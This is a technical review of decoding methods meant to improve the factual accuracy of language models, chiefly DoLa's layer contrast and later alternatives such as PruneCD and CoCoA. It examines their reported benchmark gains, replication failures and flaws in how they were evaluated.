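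| Token | Early | Late | Late ÷ early | Result without cut-off | Result with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.38 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 1% | 13% |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.35 | 7 | 6% | 87% |
| Junk | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 93% | 0% |

The top token has a late probability of 0.40, so the threshold is 0.04. The junk token's late probability is only 0.01, so it is excluded, and Olympia wins with a probability of 0.87. Without the threshold, the junk token would have won easily.

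DoLa is a strong intervention because, once a token has passed the cut-off, its late probability matters only through the ratio of late to early probability. With $\beta = 0.5$, O'Brien and Lewis's formula would give Olympia 69% instead of DoLa's 87%.

The calculation also doesn't take truth into account. If the two cities' numbers in the table were swapped, so that the model already preferred Olympia, DoLa would choose Seattle with the same 87%. The method corrects errors only if right answers tend to gain more in the late layers than wrong ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested a similar layer contrast on 200 wrong and 200 right answers, all of which a model had given with high confidence. With layer 20 of Mistral-7B as the early layer, the contrast corrected 22 of the wrong answers and made 16 of the right ones wrong.

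Finally, DoLa penalizes repetition. Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so they adopted a penalty from *CTRL* (2019). It divides the score of every previously used token by $\theta = 1.2$ before the softmax. If "Olympia" had already appeared in the answer, its score would drop from $\ln 7 = 1.95$ to 1.62, and its probability from 87% to 83%.

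Dividing every repeated token's score by the penalty would make some repetition more likely, because a token whose probability fell from the early layer to the late one has a negative log ratio. With a penalty of 1.2, a score of −0.6 would rise to −0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this by dividing positive scores and multiplying negative ones, so −0.6 becomes −0.72. On two reasoning tests, the penalty improved DoLa's results but worsened those of ordinary decoding, which suggests that it mostly corrects a side effect of the contrast.

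### Evidence that facts settle late

Chuang and colleagues motivate DoLa with an experiment on LLaMA-7B. They asked the model who the first Nigerian Nobel laureate was and when he won, and measured how far the early-exit predictions diverged from the final prediction at every token of the answer. The divergence stayed high into the last few layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but was already small by the middle layers for function words such as "was" and "the" and for words repeated from the question.

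They then looked for the same pattern in about 3,250 examples from a dataset that marks the names of people, places and organizations. For each token, they recorded which even-numbered layer's prediction differed most from the final one:

| Most divergent layer | Tokens in names | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embedding) | 35.6% | 75.6% |
| 2 to 14 | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| 16 to 30 | 59.3% | 22.3% |

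For a quarter of the name tokens, layer 30 of 32 diverged most from the final layer, so the prediction changed sharply in the last layers.

This is good evidence that LLaMA-7B processes names differently from other words, but it isn't enough to justify DoLa's contrast. Names are hard to predict, so the model's predictions of them might settle late whether they are right or wrong. Evidence for the contrast would have to show that the probability of the right name ("Olympia") rises more in the late layers than that of the wrong one ("Seattle"), across many questions the model is prone to get wrong. Neither experiment compares right names with wrong ones. The second also feeds the model existing sentences and records its prediction at each position, a procedure called *teacher forcing*. As Chuang and colleagues acknowledge, this adds noise because the model may predict an ordinary word where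 the text has a name, or the reverse.

A large divergence can also arise because the early prediction is nearly flat. *PruneCD* (2025) found that early-exit distributions can be almost uniform, with every token in the vocabulary at a probability of about 0.00001. The divergence then mainly reflects how confident the last layer is, and is weak evidence that late layers added a fact. Contrast with a flat distribution also leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged, because it divides every probability by the same constant. Li, Holtzman and colleagues had already noted this for contrast between two models. *PruneCD* therefore gets its weaker prediction by skipping eight middle layers and running the rest, instead of exiting early.

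### Results on the LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four base models from the LLaMA family. The table gives scores in percent without and with DoLa. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. On both StrategyQA and GSM8K, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | TruthfulQA, true\*informative | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
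|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

DoLa's gains of 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA stand out. In the same comparison, ITI scored 43.5% on LLaMA-7B, slightly higher than DoLa, but it had learned its directions from labelled TruthfulQA answers.

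Some of DoLa's gain comes from answering more questions. LLaMA-33B improved the most, yet its share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Refusals count as true, and its refusal rate fell much further, from 38.1% to 8.2%. When refusals are excluded from both the true answers and the total, the share of true answers rises by 13 to 14 points at all four model sizes, for instance from 28% to 42% at 7B and from 39% to 53% at 33B. So DoLa seems to have made the attempted answers more truthful, although the models attempted more questions with DoLa, so the two sets of questions are not quite the same.

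The repetition penalty may have contributed to the drop in refusals, because the prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment" and common implementations of the penalty also count the words of the prompt as already used.

Individual answers from LLaMA-33B show both effects. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the model gave the popular date of July 4, 1776, without DoLa and the correct date, August 2, with it. Asked about the effects of red shoes, the model had no comment without DoLa. With DoLa, it replied that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as false.

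Chuang and colleagues scored TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions without the final softmax, and by that method DoLa raises the 7B model's MC2 from 40.6% to 63.8%. With the softmax, DoLa's MC2 is 52.2%.

DoLa improves FACTOR scores by 0.2 to 3.7 points. With 2,994 Wikipedia items, the sampling error on a score of 70% is about 0.8 points, so the Wikipedia gains of the two largest models could be due to chance. FACTOR is closer to ordinary factual writing than TruthfulQA is, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points on FACTOR is probably a better guide to DoLa's effect on typical text.

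On GSM8K, DoLa gives no gain at 7B and gains of 1 to 3 points at the larger sizes. O'Brien and Lewis started from nearly the same scores on the same four models and gained about 4 to 8 points by contrasting them with a separate model of 1.5 billion parameters. Chuang and colleagues report much worse results for two-model contrast, with LLaMA-65B falling from 51.2% to 44.0%. But they used LLaMA-7B as the amateur, the smaller model in the contrast, and O'Brien and Lewis had found that an amateur of that size hurt performance. When Chuang and colleagues tried smaller amateurs, only the 33B model improved on ordinary decoding. The strength of the contrast may explain the remaining disagreement, since O'Brien and Lewis used $\beta = 0.5$, while Chuang and colleagues followed the original method, which scores tokens only by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. DoLa's lead over two-model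 contrast on this test may therefore reflect a weak version of two-model contrast.

Chuang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate answers to 80 open-ended questions, and it rated DoLa's higher than the ordinary answers, most clearly for the 13B and 33B models. These ratings are weak evidence of factual accuracy. For example, GPT-4 gave 8 out of 10 to DoLa's estimate of the number of atoms in a grain of salt and 4 to the ordinary answer, although DoLa's answer wrongly gave table salt two sodium atoms for each chlorine atom and reached two different totals.

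The models sampled tokens at random for these open-ended questions, so the cut-off alone could have improved the answers by removing improbable tokens. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that, in models that answer questions about images, the cut-off alone did as well as several contrastive methods under random sampling, although it has no connection with hallucination. This objection doesn't apply to the TruthfulQA answers or the two reasoning tests, where Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, which always passes the cut-off, so the cut-off alone cannot change the choice.

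Outside the LLaMA family, the results depend heavily on the model. On MPT-7B, a base model from MosaicML, the true\*informative score rose from 26.6% to 46.0%, with small gains on FACTOR and StrategyQA and none on GSM8K. On GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, DoLa lowered the FACTOR scores from 41.0% to 22.2% on news and from 31.6% to 20.9% on Wikipedia, both below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that such a small model has learned too few facts for its layers to differ in a useful way. They also concede that DoLa cannot correct misinformation learned in training. The gains on TruthfulQA presumably come from questions about myths whose refutation the model had also learned.

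DoLa adds little computation. The model computes all its layers anyway, so the only extra work is applying the output head to eight or ten vectors from earlier layers and comparing the results. Time per token increased by a factor of 1.01 to 1.08, for example from 45.4 to 48.0 milliseconds on LLaMA-7B. Contrasting two models can also add little computation. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that their small amateur model adds about 3% to the computation of the 65B model.

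### Which layers to compare

Chuang and colleagues divide the model's layers into two to four ranges, called *buckets*, and DoLa searches only the even-numbered layers of one bucket. LLaMA-7B has two buckets, layers 0 to 15 and 16 to 31, and the 80-layer LLaMA-65B has four buckets of twenty layers each. To choose a bucket, they ran DoLa with each one on held-out examples of the task and kept the one that scored best.

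For every LLaMA model, the highest bucket worked best on TruthfulQA and the lowest on FACTOR and GSM8K. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers. A TruthfulQA answer is short, and a few crucial words decide whether it is true. The model's predictions for those words keep changing until late layers, so a fairly late layer makes a useful contrast. FACTOR scores whole sentences, which consist mostly of ordinary words that the model has settled by the middle layers. For such words, a high layer predicts almost the same as the last one, so all the ratios are close to 1 and small accidental differences decide the scores. A very low layer has predicted little yet, and if its distribution is fairly flat, dividing by it leaves the predictions for ordinary words mostly unchanged.

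The layer matters a great deal. As a control, Chuang and colleagues picked the premature layer at random and tested the result on FACTOR:

| Model | News: no contrast | News: random layer | News: DoLa | Wikipedia: no contrast | Wikipedia: random layer | Wikipedia: DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 61.1 | 53.8 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 54.8 | 66.2 |
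| LLaMA-33B | 63.8 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 72.2 | 67.2 | 72.4 |

Contrasting with a randomly chosen layer did worse than using no contrast on the three larger models, by as much as 8 points. On the smallest model it helped a little, but less than contrasting with the layer DoLa selects.

These results show that using a bad layer hurts performance, but they don't show that the layer with the largest divergence is the best one. A simpler variant, which picks one premature layer using held-out examples and applies it to every token, beat the full method in seven of the eight FACTOR comparisons. On LLaMA-65B it reached 67.5% on news and 73.5% on Wikipedia. It used only low layers, between 2 and 10. If choosing a new layer for each token captured the moment a fact emerges, we would expect it to do better than a fixed layer.

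Letting the early layer change requires less tuning than fixing it. DoLa needs two to four trial runs, against 16 to 40 for testing every candidate layer separately. The best fixed layer can also depend on the sample. On two random samples of GSM8K problems, the best fixed layer for LLaMA-7B was layer 10 in one and layer 2 in the other, and the layer that was best on the first sample did worse on the second. DoLa with the low bucket scored well on both.

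Choosing a bucket for a new task still requires a validation set, a collection of examples with known answers that resemble the real questions. Chuang and colleagues had none for their open-ended chatbot questions, so they reused the low bucket that had worked on GSM8K. Chatbot users ask for single dates and long explanations in the same conversation, so any single bucket will probably suit only some of the answers.

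## Why layer contrast helps some models and not others

DoLa's reported gains came almost entirely from the original LLaMA models of 2023. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on ten models from seven families, and most of the models gained nothing. It also found an error in the original multiple-choice scoring that accounts for much of DoLa's apparent gain on those tests.

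### Ten models

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice track and the news part of FACTOR. For each model, they tried four buckets of candidate layers with a cut-off of 0.1, then six cut-offs from 0 to 0.9 with the best bucket. The table gives percentage scores without DoLa and with it, using the DoLa settings that gave the highest MC1 on TruthfulQA and the highest accuracy on FACTOR. Pythia and OLMo are open research models, and Qwen is Alibaba's model family.

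| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
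| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA-7B clearly improved on both benchmarks. Pythia gained on TruthfulQA but lost 3 points on FACTOR. Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo barely changed. Reporting the best of nine settings for each model should overstate DoLa's benefit, which makes the lack of gains more convincing.

The choice of cut-off exaggerates Qwen 2 72B's fall from 63% to 46% on MC2 with DoLa. Da Silva and colleagues used 0.5 for this model because it gave the best MC1. At 0.1, MC2 was 60%, though it stayed below the score without DoLa at every setting they tried.

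DoLa's effect on Qwen 2 7B is uncertain, because the model's MC2 without DoLa is 58% in the main results but 49% in the appendix. If the lower figure is correct, DoLa raised the score slightly. However, the appendix's three baseline scores for this model are probably a copying error, because they match its scores for DoLa with the lowest bucket to four decimals.

### A bonus for longer answers

A multiple-choice answer's score is a sum of log-probabilities, but DoLa's contrast score $\mathcal{F}$ is not a log-probability until a softmax has normalized it:

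$$\log \hat p(x_t) = \mathcal{F}(x_t) - Z_t, \qquad Z_t = \log \sum_w e^{\mathcal{F}(w)}.$$

Chuang and colleagues summed $\mathcal{F}$ without subtracting $Z_t$. This gives each token a bonus of $Z_t$, which is never negative when there is no cut-off. Longer answers have more tokens and so include more of these bonuses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question has a false answer of three tokens and a true answer of six, and that $Z_t$ is 4 at every position:

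| Answer | Tokens | $\mathcal{F}$ per token | Sum without softmax | Sum with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 3 | 2.0 | 6 | −6 |
| True | 6 | 1.5 | 9 | −15 |

The false answer has the higher score per token. Without the softmax, the true answer still scores higher overall because it is longer, and MC2 for this question is 95%. Applying the softmax reverses the ranking and lowers MC2 to about 0.01%. If the false answer were the longer one, leaving out the softmax would favour it just as strongly.

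To measure the effect of length alone, Da Silva and colleagues dropped the layer contrast. They took the last layer's logits, shifted them so that none was negative, added 20 to each and summed them without a softmax. The table compares the resulting MC2 scores, in percent, with DoLa's.

| Model | Ordinary scoring | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Constant added, no contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
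| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

With the original scoring, a constant that contains no information about truth did as well as DoLa on LLaMA-7B. Llama 3 and Mistral seem to gain about 15 points from DoLa, but only without the softmax. TruthfulQA evidently rewards a preference for longer answers.

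For LLaMA-7B, the softmax cuts DoLa's gain in MC2 from 23 points (41% to 64%) to 11 (41% to 52%). MC1 rises from 26% to 32% with the cut-off switched off, but at the other five cut-offs it was no higher than without DoLa. A cut-off can rule out a token that appears in a reference answer, which ruins that answer's score however good the rest of it is. Text generation needs the cut-off to keep out junk tokens, so the setting that improves MC1 is unsuitable for generating text.

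The error doesn't affect DoLa's results on written answers, because a softmax doesn't change the order of the tokens and greedy decoding picks the top-ranked one. It also seems to matter little on FACTOR, whose false sentences differ from the true one by only a few words. LLaMA-7B scored 63% on FACTOR with the softmax, compared with 62% in the original study.

### Early predictions with little to contrast

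DoLa relies on correct answers gaining more probability than incorrect ones in the late layers. Da Silva and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA questions by applying early exit at every layer. Typically, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answer tokens both stayed very low until the same layer, where they began to rise sharply.

To see why this is a problem, suppose that in the example of Washington's capital, layer 16 instead gives both Seattle and Olympia a probability of 0.00001, and the last layer gives them 0.40 and 0.35. Dividing the last layer's probabilities by layer 16's gives 40,000 for Seattle and 35,000 for Olympia, so DoLa still picks Seattle, which is wrong. In the earlier version, DoLa picked Olympia only because layer 16 already gave Seattle a probability of 0.38.

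*PruneCD* measured how flat the early predictions are, using entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and highest if all tokens are equally likely. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the final predictions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 1.37, about the same as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The early-exit predictions averaged 11.75. The highest possible value for this model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76, so the early predictions contained almost no information. On average, fewer than one of their top 25 tokens was also in the final top 25.

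Flat early-layer predictions would explain the odd pattern in the replication. Contrast with a completely flat prediction has no effect once a softmax is applied. Consistent with this, DoLa's scores on Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, with no cut-off and all layers as candidates, were within 0.3 points of those from ordinary decoding on all three TruthfulQA measures. Without the softmax, contrast with a flat prediction adds a constant to each token's score, equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is between 10 and 12 for these models. Da Silva and colleagues deliberately added a constant per token in much the same way.

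DoLa's search for the most divergent layer doesn't help, because it usually picks the lowest available layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *PruneCD* found that DoLa consistently chose layer 16 when searching layers 16 to 31, and layer 0 when searching layers 0 to 15. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) report in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* that on TruthfulQA it chose layer 16 of LLaMA-7B in over 80% of cases. DoLa selects a layer separately for each token, but the result is close to using a fixed layer, which fits the earlier finding that a well-chosen fixed layer did better on FACTOR.

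Flatness can explain why DoLa has no effect, but not why it harms the Qwen models. On FACTOR, Qwen 2 72B scored 81% when DoLa searched the lowest quarter of the layers and 62% when it searched the highest. Late layers may already predict something close to the final answer, in which case the contrast penalizes good tokens along with bad ones. *Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage in its baseline tests of DoLa, which used the upper half of the layers. MC1 fell from 38.3% to 21.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B, from 39.8% to 29.9% on the 14B model and from 42.7% to 23.4% on the 32B model.

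Nobody has established why models differ. Da Silva and colleagues compared numbers of layers and attention heads, vocabulary sizes and other design choices, and found no pattern. They also considered a second stage of pretraining, common in recent models, but OLMo's predictions looked much the same before and after it. They suggest the amount of training text may matter too. Pythia and LLaMA-7B, the two models that gained on TruthfulQA, trained on about 0.3 and 1 trillion tokens, less than any other tested model with a published figure. However, OLMo's correct and incorrect tokens already rose together after only 0.1 trillion tokens, so a small amount of training can't be enough to make DoLa work.

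Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, describe a different obstacle in FLAN-T5, a Google model with one network to read the prompt and another to write the answer. Every layer of the writing network uses the prompt again, and the model's early-exit predictions are unstable. In one example, the required word "lacking" ranked 192nd at layer 2, 5,585th at layer 8 and 5th at the last layer, and the contrast moved it to first place. But on an instruction-following test, DoLa raised accuracy from 20.4% to 22.9% on the smallest model and lowered it from 28.8% to 25.3% on the largest. The test doesn't measure factual accuracy, but it shows that the contrast can help or hurt depending on when the relevant word emerges.

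### DoLa on written answers

Da Silva and colleagues did not retest written answers, because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 judges for TruthfulQA. *PruneCD* and Subbalakshmi and colleagues partly fill this gap with their runs of DoLa as a baseline. The table gives the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, in percent, without and with DoLa.

| Model | *PruneCD* | Subbalakshmi and colleagues |
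|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.3 → 52.6 | 37.8 → 44.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.8 → 71.2 | 49.9 → 48.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | not tested | 42.6 → 32.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | not tested | 42.7 → 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | not tested | 52.2 → 34.3 |

The two papers disagree about the same Mistral model. They used different judges, and only *PruneCD* searched both halves of the layers, so either difference might explain the disagreement.

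The large gain on Llama in *PruneCD* came from more informative answers, whose share rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, while the share of true answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1%. DoLa made the model less likely to refuse. The repetition penalty is a more likely cause than the contrast, as it may have been for LLaMA-33B, because contrast with a nearly flat prediction should rarely change which token greedy decoding picks.

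### A pruned copy of the model

If early exit gives a poor comparison, one remedy is to compare the last layer with something else. The groups that proposed each method reported the gains below, except where a rival group ran the method as a baseline.

*PruneCD* compares the full model with a copy that skips a few layers. It first shortlists the half of the layers whose removal least harms the model's predictions of ordinary text. It then removes these layers one at a time and selects the ones whose removal lowers MC1 on TruthfulQA the most. The idea is that the selected layers contribute facts rather than fluency, so the copy should still write fluently but get more facts wrong. The method skips between three and eight of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

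The copy's predictions are much sharper than early-exit ones because it still runs the last layers. In the entropy test, a pruned version of the model averaged an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. The full model and the copy can run as a batch of two, so generation slowed only from 35.8 to 33.7 tokens per second.

The table gives results without and with the method, in percent. All four models are instruction-tuned.

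| Model | True × informative | MC1 | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3 → 79.0 | 38.6 → 42.8 | 67.0 → 67.5 | 77.2 → 81.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.9 → 60.0 | 31.0 → 36.1 | 52.3 → 53.4 | 66.0 → 70.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.6 → 58.1 | 26.8 → 27.6 | 33.4 → 34.2 | 35.9 → 39.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 → 77.3 | 47.1 → 48.1 | 65.6 → 66.6 | 51.6 → 54.1 |

The jump from 37.3% to 79.0% is less impressive than it looks. With the method, Llama-3.1-8B often wrote "I have no comment" and then briefly explained its uncertainty. The judges counted such answers as both true and informative, so the model could raise its score without answering the question.

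On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the fact, the gains are about 1 point or less. The gains on GSM8K's maths problems are larger, and most of them remained with one setting for every task. O'Brien and Lewis saw a similar pattern when they contrasted two separate models, which improved written reasoning but slightly worsened factual recall.

### Attention and the trend across layers

Sakai and colleagues keep DoLa's formula but choose the early layer by its attention weights, which show how much each earlier token influences the current position. They average the weights over all heads and try three rules. The first picks the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's, the second picks the layer with the most spread-out attention (highest entropy), and the third picks the layer with the most concentrated (lowest entropy).

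On LLaMA-7B, choosing the most concentrated attention raised MC2 to 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for DoLa and 40.4% without contrast. MC1 was slightly lower than with DoLa (33.4% against 34.6%). Differences on FACTOR were small. For example, LLaMA-7B scored 62.6% on the Wikipedia items with the best rule and 62.1% with DoLa.

These multiple-choice gains may include the bonus for length, since Sakai and colleagues followed DoLa's original evaluation protocol. Their Mistral-7B results also suggest this. DoLa and all three attention rules raised MC2 from 48.0% to between 56.3% and 56.4%, whereas Da Silva and colleagues found no gain on Mistral once they applied the softmax. Using only half of the attention heads to choose the layer also made no difference. If the choice of layer doesn't matter, the gain probably comes from something all the layers share, such as a bonus per token. The scores don't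 establish this, however, because DoLa's 56.5% on LLaMA-7B matches neither the normalized nor the unnormalized result in the replication.

Another method, END (Wu et al., 2025), follows each candidate token's probability through many layers instead of comparing two. It is based on the observation that the probability of factual tokens tends to rise sharply across layers. END computes an entropy from each token's changes from layer to layer and uses it to adjust the final prediction.

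*PruneCD* tested a reimplementation of END as a baseline, which provides some evidence from a rival group. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, END raised MC1 from 38.6% to 40.0% and MC2 from 58.6% to 60.3%, but TriviaQA scores stayed at about 67%. On the 3B model, it lowered GSM8K accuracy from 66.0% to 61.8%. Using more layers does not seem to have clearly improved recall.

### Disagreement between the middle layers

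Subbalakshmi and colleagues don't use early exit at all. Their method, CoCoA, starts from the hypothesis that a false statement leaves less stable activations in the middle layers than a true one. When several next tokens are plausible, the model writes a short continuation, or *span*, from each. CoCoA then averages the activations over the tokens of a span $S$ to get one vector $H_j$ for each layer $j$, and measures how much this vector turns between neighbouring layers:

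$$D(S) = \frac{1}{n-m+1}\sum_{j=m}^{n-1}\big(1 - \cos(H_j, H_{j+1})\big).$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the first and last of the middle layers, which make up about a third of the network. The method keeps the span with the highest value of

$$\log p(S)\,\big(1 + \alpha D(S)\big).$$

Because $\log p(S)$ is negative, disagreement lowers the score. For example, when $\alpha = 1$, two spans with log-probabilities of −2.0 and −2.2 and disagreements of 0.3 and 0.1 have scores of −2.60 and −2.42, so the less probable span scores higher.

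On written TruthfulQA answers, the product of truth and informativeness rose from 37.8% to 50.2% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 49.9% to 53.4% on Mistral. It fell from 42.7% to 40.2% on Qwen-2.5-14B and hardly changed on the 7B and 32B Qwen models. Nearly all the shares of true answers are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a sample of about 400 questions instead of the full 817. With 400 questions, the sampling error on each share is about 2 points, so only the Llama gain is clearly large enough to trust.

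Part of this gain comes from comparing whole spans rather than from penalizing disagreement between layers. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the penalty but keeps the span comparison, and Llama then scored 42.2%, about a third of the way from the baseline to the full method. Among questions that the model didn't refuse, the span comparison alone accounted for more than half of the gain. Ordinary decoding scored 40.0% on these questions, the method without the penalty scored 51.9%, and the full method scored 60.8%.

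The evidence from other tasks is modest. With CoCoA, Qwen-2.5-14B matched the reference answer exactly on 51.2% of Natural Questions, up from 48.3%, but a judge rated slightly fewer of its answers true. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.6% to 71.8%. For news articles, the share of summaries that the judge considered faithful to the source rose from 73.1% to 76.9%. CoCoA takes about 1.3 times as long per token as greedy decoding.

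### A comparator trained to hallucinate

The early layers of a model weren't trained to make mistakes, so there is no guarantee that contrasting with them will remove any. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators*, instead train one comparison model on false answers and another on true ones. Both start from a Llama 2 base model and learn through LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The training data consists of about 40,000 instructions with factual and hallucinated responses. During generation, the three models' probabilities combine as

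$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{target}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{true}}(x)^{\beta}}{p_{\text{false}}(x)^{\gamma}},$$

with the usual cut-off for implausible tokens. The exponents $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each comparison. This is close to DExperts, with true and false text in place of polite and toxic text.

Yang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. ICD is an earlier method that uses only a comparator trained to hallucinate.

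| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| SFT on the factual responses | 35.0 | 52.8 | 27.4 |
| DPO on factual and hallucinated pairs | 38.0 | 55.3 | 29.7 |
| DoLa | 33.0 | 60.8 | 29.5 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |
| Both comparators | 50.7 | 76.0 | 51.0 |

The comparators gained 13 points on MC1, while fine-tuning the chat model directly on the same material barely helped. ICD's gain of almost 9 points is useful evidence because a rival group measured it. However, DoLa's MC2 rose while its MC1 fell, which may mean that length also raises these scores. If so, length could account for some of the comparators' gain.

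Results were much weaker when Yang and colleagues asked the model to decide whether a reply in a dialogue contained a hallucination. The comparators raised accuracy from 45.1% to 50.2%, about the same as guessing. The method also loses much of DoLa's appeal because it requires labelled data, fine-tuning and two additional models at every token.

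## Whether the gains survive stricter tests

Most of the large gains so far were reported on early base models, by the groups that proposed the methods, or both. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) tested steering and layer contrast on a newer instruction-tuned model and found no reliable gain from either. The study directly tests whether the gains hold up, but its key comparisons are small and some of its figures conflict.

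### The controlled study

Sun starts from the premise that newer models leave less room for improvement. Without any intervention, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave true and informative answers to 61% of TruthfulQA questions and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 76%. The original LLaMA models reached at most 49%, even with DoLa.

The study covers 15 methods, five models with between one and 70 billion parameters, and three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and HaluEval QA, which tests for hallucination on questions that come with background knowledge. Sun applied six controls:

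1. Methods that need training learned from 512 HaluEval QA examples, so they saw no TruthfulQA questions.
2. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-235B, served as judges, with three versions of the judging prompt.
3. Each method had to beat ordinary decoding with a different temperature or top-p setting.
4. Sun repeated comparisons on answers of similar length and on answers that were not refusals.
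5. Resampling the questions 10,000 times gave 95% confidence intervals.
6. Three random seeds showed how much scores vary by chance, which was about 1.3 points either way.

The coverage is thinner than these totals suggest. Sun reports DoLa and ITI scores for only one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 100 TruthfulQA questions:

| Method | True (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 |
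| Temperature 0.3 | not stated | not stated | 61 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65 | 67 | 58 |
| ITI, best of three strengths | 68 | 65 | 56 |
| Two-model contrast | 93 | 61 | 57 |
| TRACE-LD | 68 | 72 | 60 |
| HiddenSteer | 58 | 60 | 53 |
| LoRA | 59 | 57 | 49 |
| Self-critique | 75 | 83 | 71 |

TRACE-LD is a small trained network that adjusts the logits, and HiddenSteer is another trained adapter. In self-critique, the model criticises its first answer and revises it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers, raised the combined score from 61% to 73% in a separate run on 200 questions. Sun reports that ITI scored 2 points below greedy decoding, although the scores in the table differ by 3 points.

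Neither the DoLa row nor the ITI row shows that the method has no effect. Suppose that two methods answer the same $n$ questions and that exactly one of them succeeds on a share $d$ of these. If their scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{d/n}.$$

TRACE-LD did better than greedy decoding on 72 of the 817 questions and worse on 88, so $d$ is 0.196 and the standard error is 1.5 points. If DoLa and ITI differ from greedy decoding about as often, their standard error on 100 questions is 4.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +8 points for DoLa and from −12 to +6 for ITI. Gains of 12 to 14 points, which the two methods achieved on LLaMA-7B, are therefore unlikely on this model. The intervals are still consistent with a useful gain of 5 points or a loss of 5. With 100 questions, a true effect must be about 12 points for the test to have an 80%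 chance of detecting it.

Sun also had to reimplement both methods, because the official code doesn't support Llama 3. The paper doesn't test these reimplementations on LLaMA-7B or Alpaca, where a correct version should reproduce the known gains. For ITI, Sun tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, while Li and colleagues used 15. A strength of 1 worked best of the three, so a higher strength might not have helped, but with so few questions, noise could easily hide the best setting.

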